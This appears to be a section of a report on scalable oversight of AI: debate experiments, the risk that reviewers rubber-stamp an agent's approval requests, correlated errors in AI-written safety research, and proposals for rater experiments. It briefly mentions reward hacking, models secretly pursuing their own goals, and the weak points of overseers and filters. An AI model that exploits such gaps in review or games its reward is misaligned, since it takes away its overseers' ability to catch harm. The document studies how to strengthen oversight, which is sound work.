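An adviser assigned a random side is an easy baseline to beat, because it argues for the wrong answer about half the time. An AI system in ordinary use is a harder baseline, because it gives the answer it rates most likely, and people know it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges beat this harder baseline with a leading model. But they tested only simple methods, whereas Rahman and colleagues let judges question both debaters over three rounds, and the debaters could cite scientific sources.

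Earlier debate experiments also gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a story, although earlier, shorter debates on the same set of questions had not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts three likely reasons for the difference: the 2023 debates were longer, and their judges couldn't read the story at all and could ask the debaters questions.

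*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific topics with no secret text. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser produced no improvement. This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between the two statements.

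Replacing people with weaker AI judges gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Training with AI judges may still be useful. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit their reward less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

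### Approving an agent's actions

Judges in these experiments know they are looking for mistakes, but someone supervising an AI agent at work may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and one request is harmful. An overseer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, while spending 30 seconds on each request would take more than eight hours. Approving by habit is therefore tempting on any single request, even though it removes the protection entirely. In the off-switch game, asking this overseer has the same value to the agent as acting without asking.

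Such approvals would also be misleading training data. At β = 1, the choice formula turns 999 approvals out of 1,000 into an average gap of 6.9 points between the agent's actions and doing nothing. The developer would conclude that the overseer strongly values the agent's work, even though the overseer may not have looked at it.

AISI wants researchers to study how people can stay attentive when nearly everything they review is fine. It expects automated filters to do most of the early screening and people to confirm any costly response. If a filter passes on only the 20 most suspicious of our 1,000 requests, and the harmful one is among them, the reviewer has much more reason to read carefully. But people never see the harmful requests that the filter misses. AISI also points out that reviewers may not know the code they are checking, so even an attentive reviewer could miss a harmful change.

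*The Oversight Game* (2025) models the overseer as a player who decides when to check the agent, and proves that under certain conditions the agent can keep oversight to a minimum without losing its safety guarantees. However, a tired reviewer who approves by habit is unlikely to check at the right moments.

Time pressure and institutional incentives can bias an overseer before the review starts. If a company has already announced a model's launch date, rejecting the model causes an immediate, visible delay, while a mistaken approval may cause no visible harm for months. Recchia and colleagues suggest that such incentives, together with a model's good record, could incline an evaluator to believe the model is safe. They recommend testing whether oversight methods still work when the judge already expects a particular answer.

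A company could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of step reduces overreliance. The company could also slip in requests it knows are harmful and count how many the reviewers catch. Neither measure removes the pressure to approve, but the second would show how much protection the reviews provide.

### Errors with a shared cause

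Developers increasingly use AI agents for safety research, so people may soon have to judge whether a large body of AI-written research shows that the next model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Their main concern is with correlated errors. Suppose we start by thinking that there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers then each give evidence against this, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, they reduce the risk to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the risk is

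0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

A reviewer who treats the papers as independent would underestimate the risk a hundredfold, even if every paper is correct given its assumptions. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be more correlated because copies of a model have the same weights and training. AIs would also produce much more research, which could pressure reviewers to work quickly.

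If training discourages every mistake that reviewers notice, the remaining mistakes will be ones they tend to miss. In many fields, later experiments would reveal such mistakes, but a company may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers that the safety research was wrong.

Debate doesn't easily solve this. It reduces a question to one disputed step, which works well for the count of primes because a wrong total must include a wrong step. In the ten-paper example, each paper may be sound by itself, and the mistake is in how the reviewer combines them. Bob could object that the papers share an assumption, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely it is to be false and how much the conclusion depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking up a problem is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole. They support this with an argument, not an experiment,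 and suggest testing it by having non-experts assess research whose results experts already know.

### Testing confidence, time and discussion

AISI proposes several experiments that could show which biases oversight methods can overcome. One would give more weight to judgements that raters are confident about. Carro and colleagues' results support this approach. Confident judgements after a debate were more reliable, and a weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But confidence also rose after research into GPT-4's wrong answers. If three judges are 90% confident in a wrong answer and four are 60% confident in the right one, adding up their confidence gives the wrong answer 270 points and the right one 240.

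Another proposal is to vary how long people spend on each judgement, given that slower judgements mean fewer labels. Suppose ten minutes of rater time is enough for either one careful judgement that is right 80% of the time or five quick ones from different people, each right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of the five is right 84% of the time. But on questions where a shared bias leaves each person 30% likely to be right, the majority is right 16% of the time. AISI suggests that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions, and asks whether they can learn to do so. This could save time on questions that raters can't answer anyway, if they can recognise those questions.

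AISI also asks whether raters should discuss a question before they answer. Discussion could spread a fact that only one person noticed, but it could also spread a mistake. Carro and colleagues found that when panel members were similar, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those who were right had been more confident. In more diverse panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often. An experiment on discussion should therefore record each rater's answer before anyone speaks and vary the makeup of the panels.
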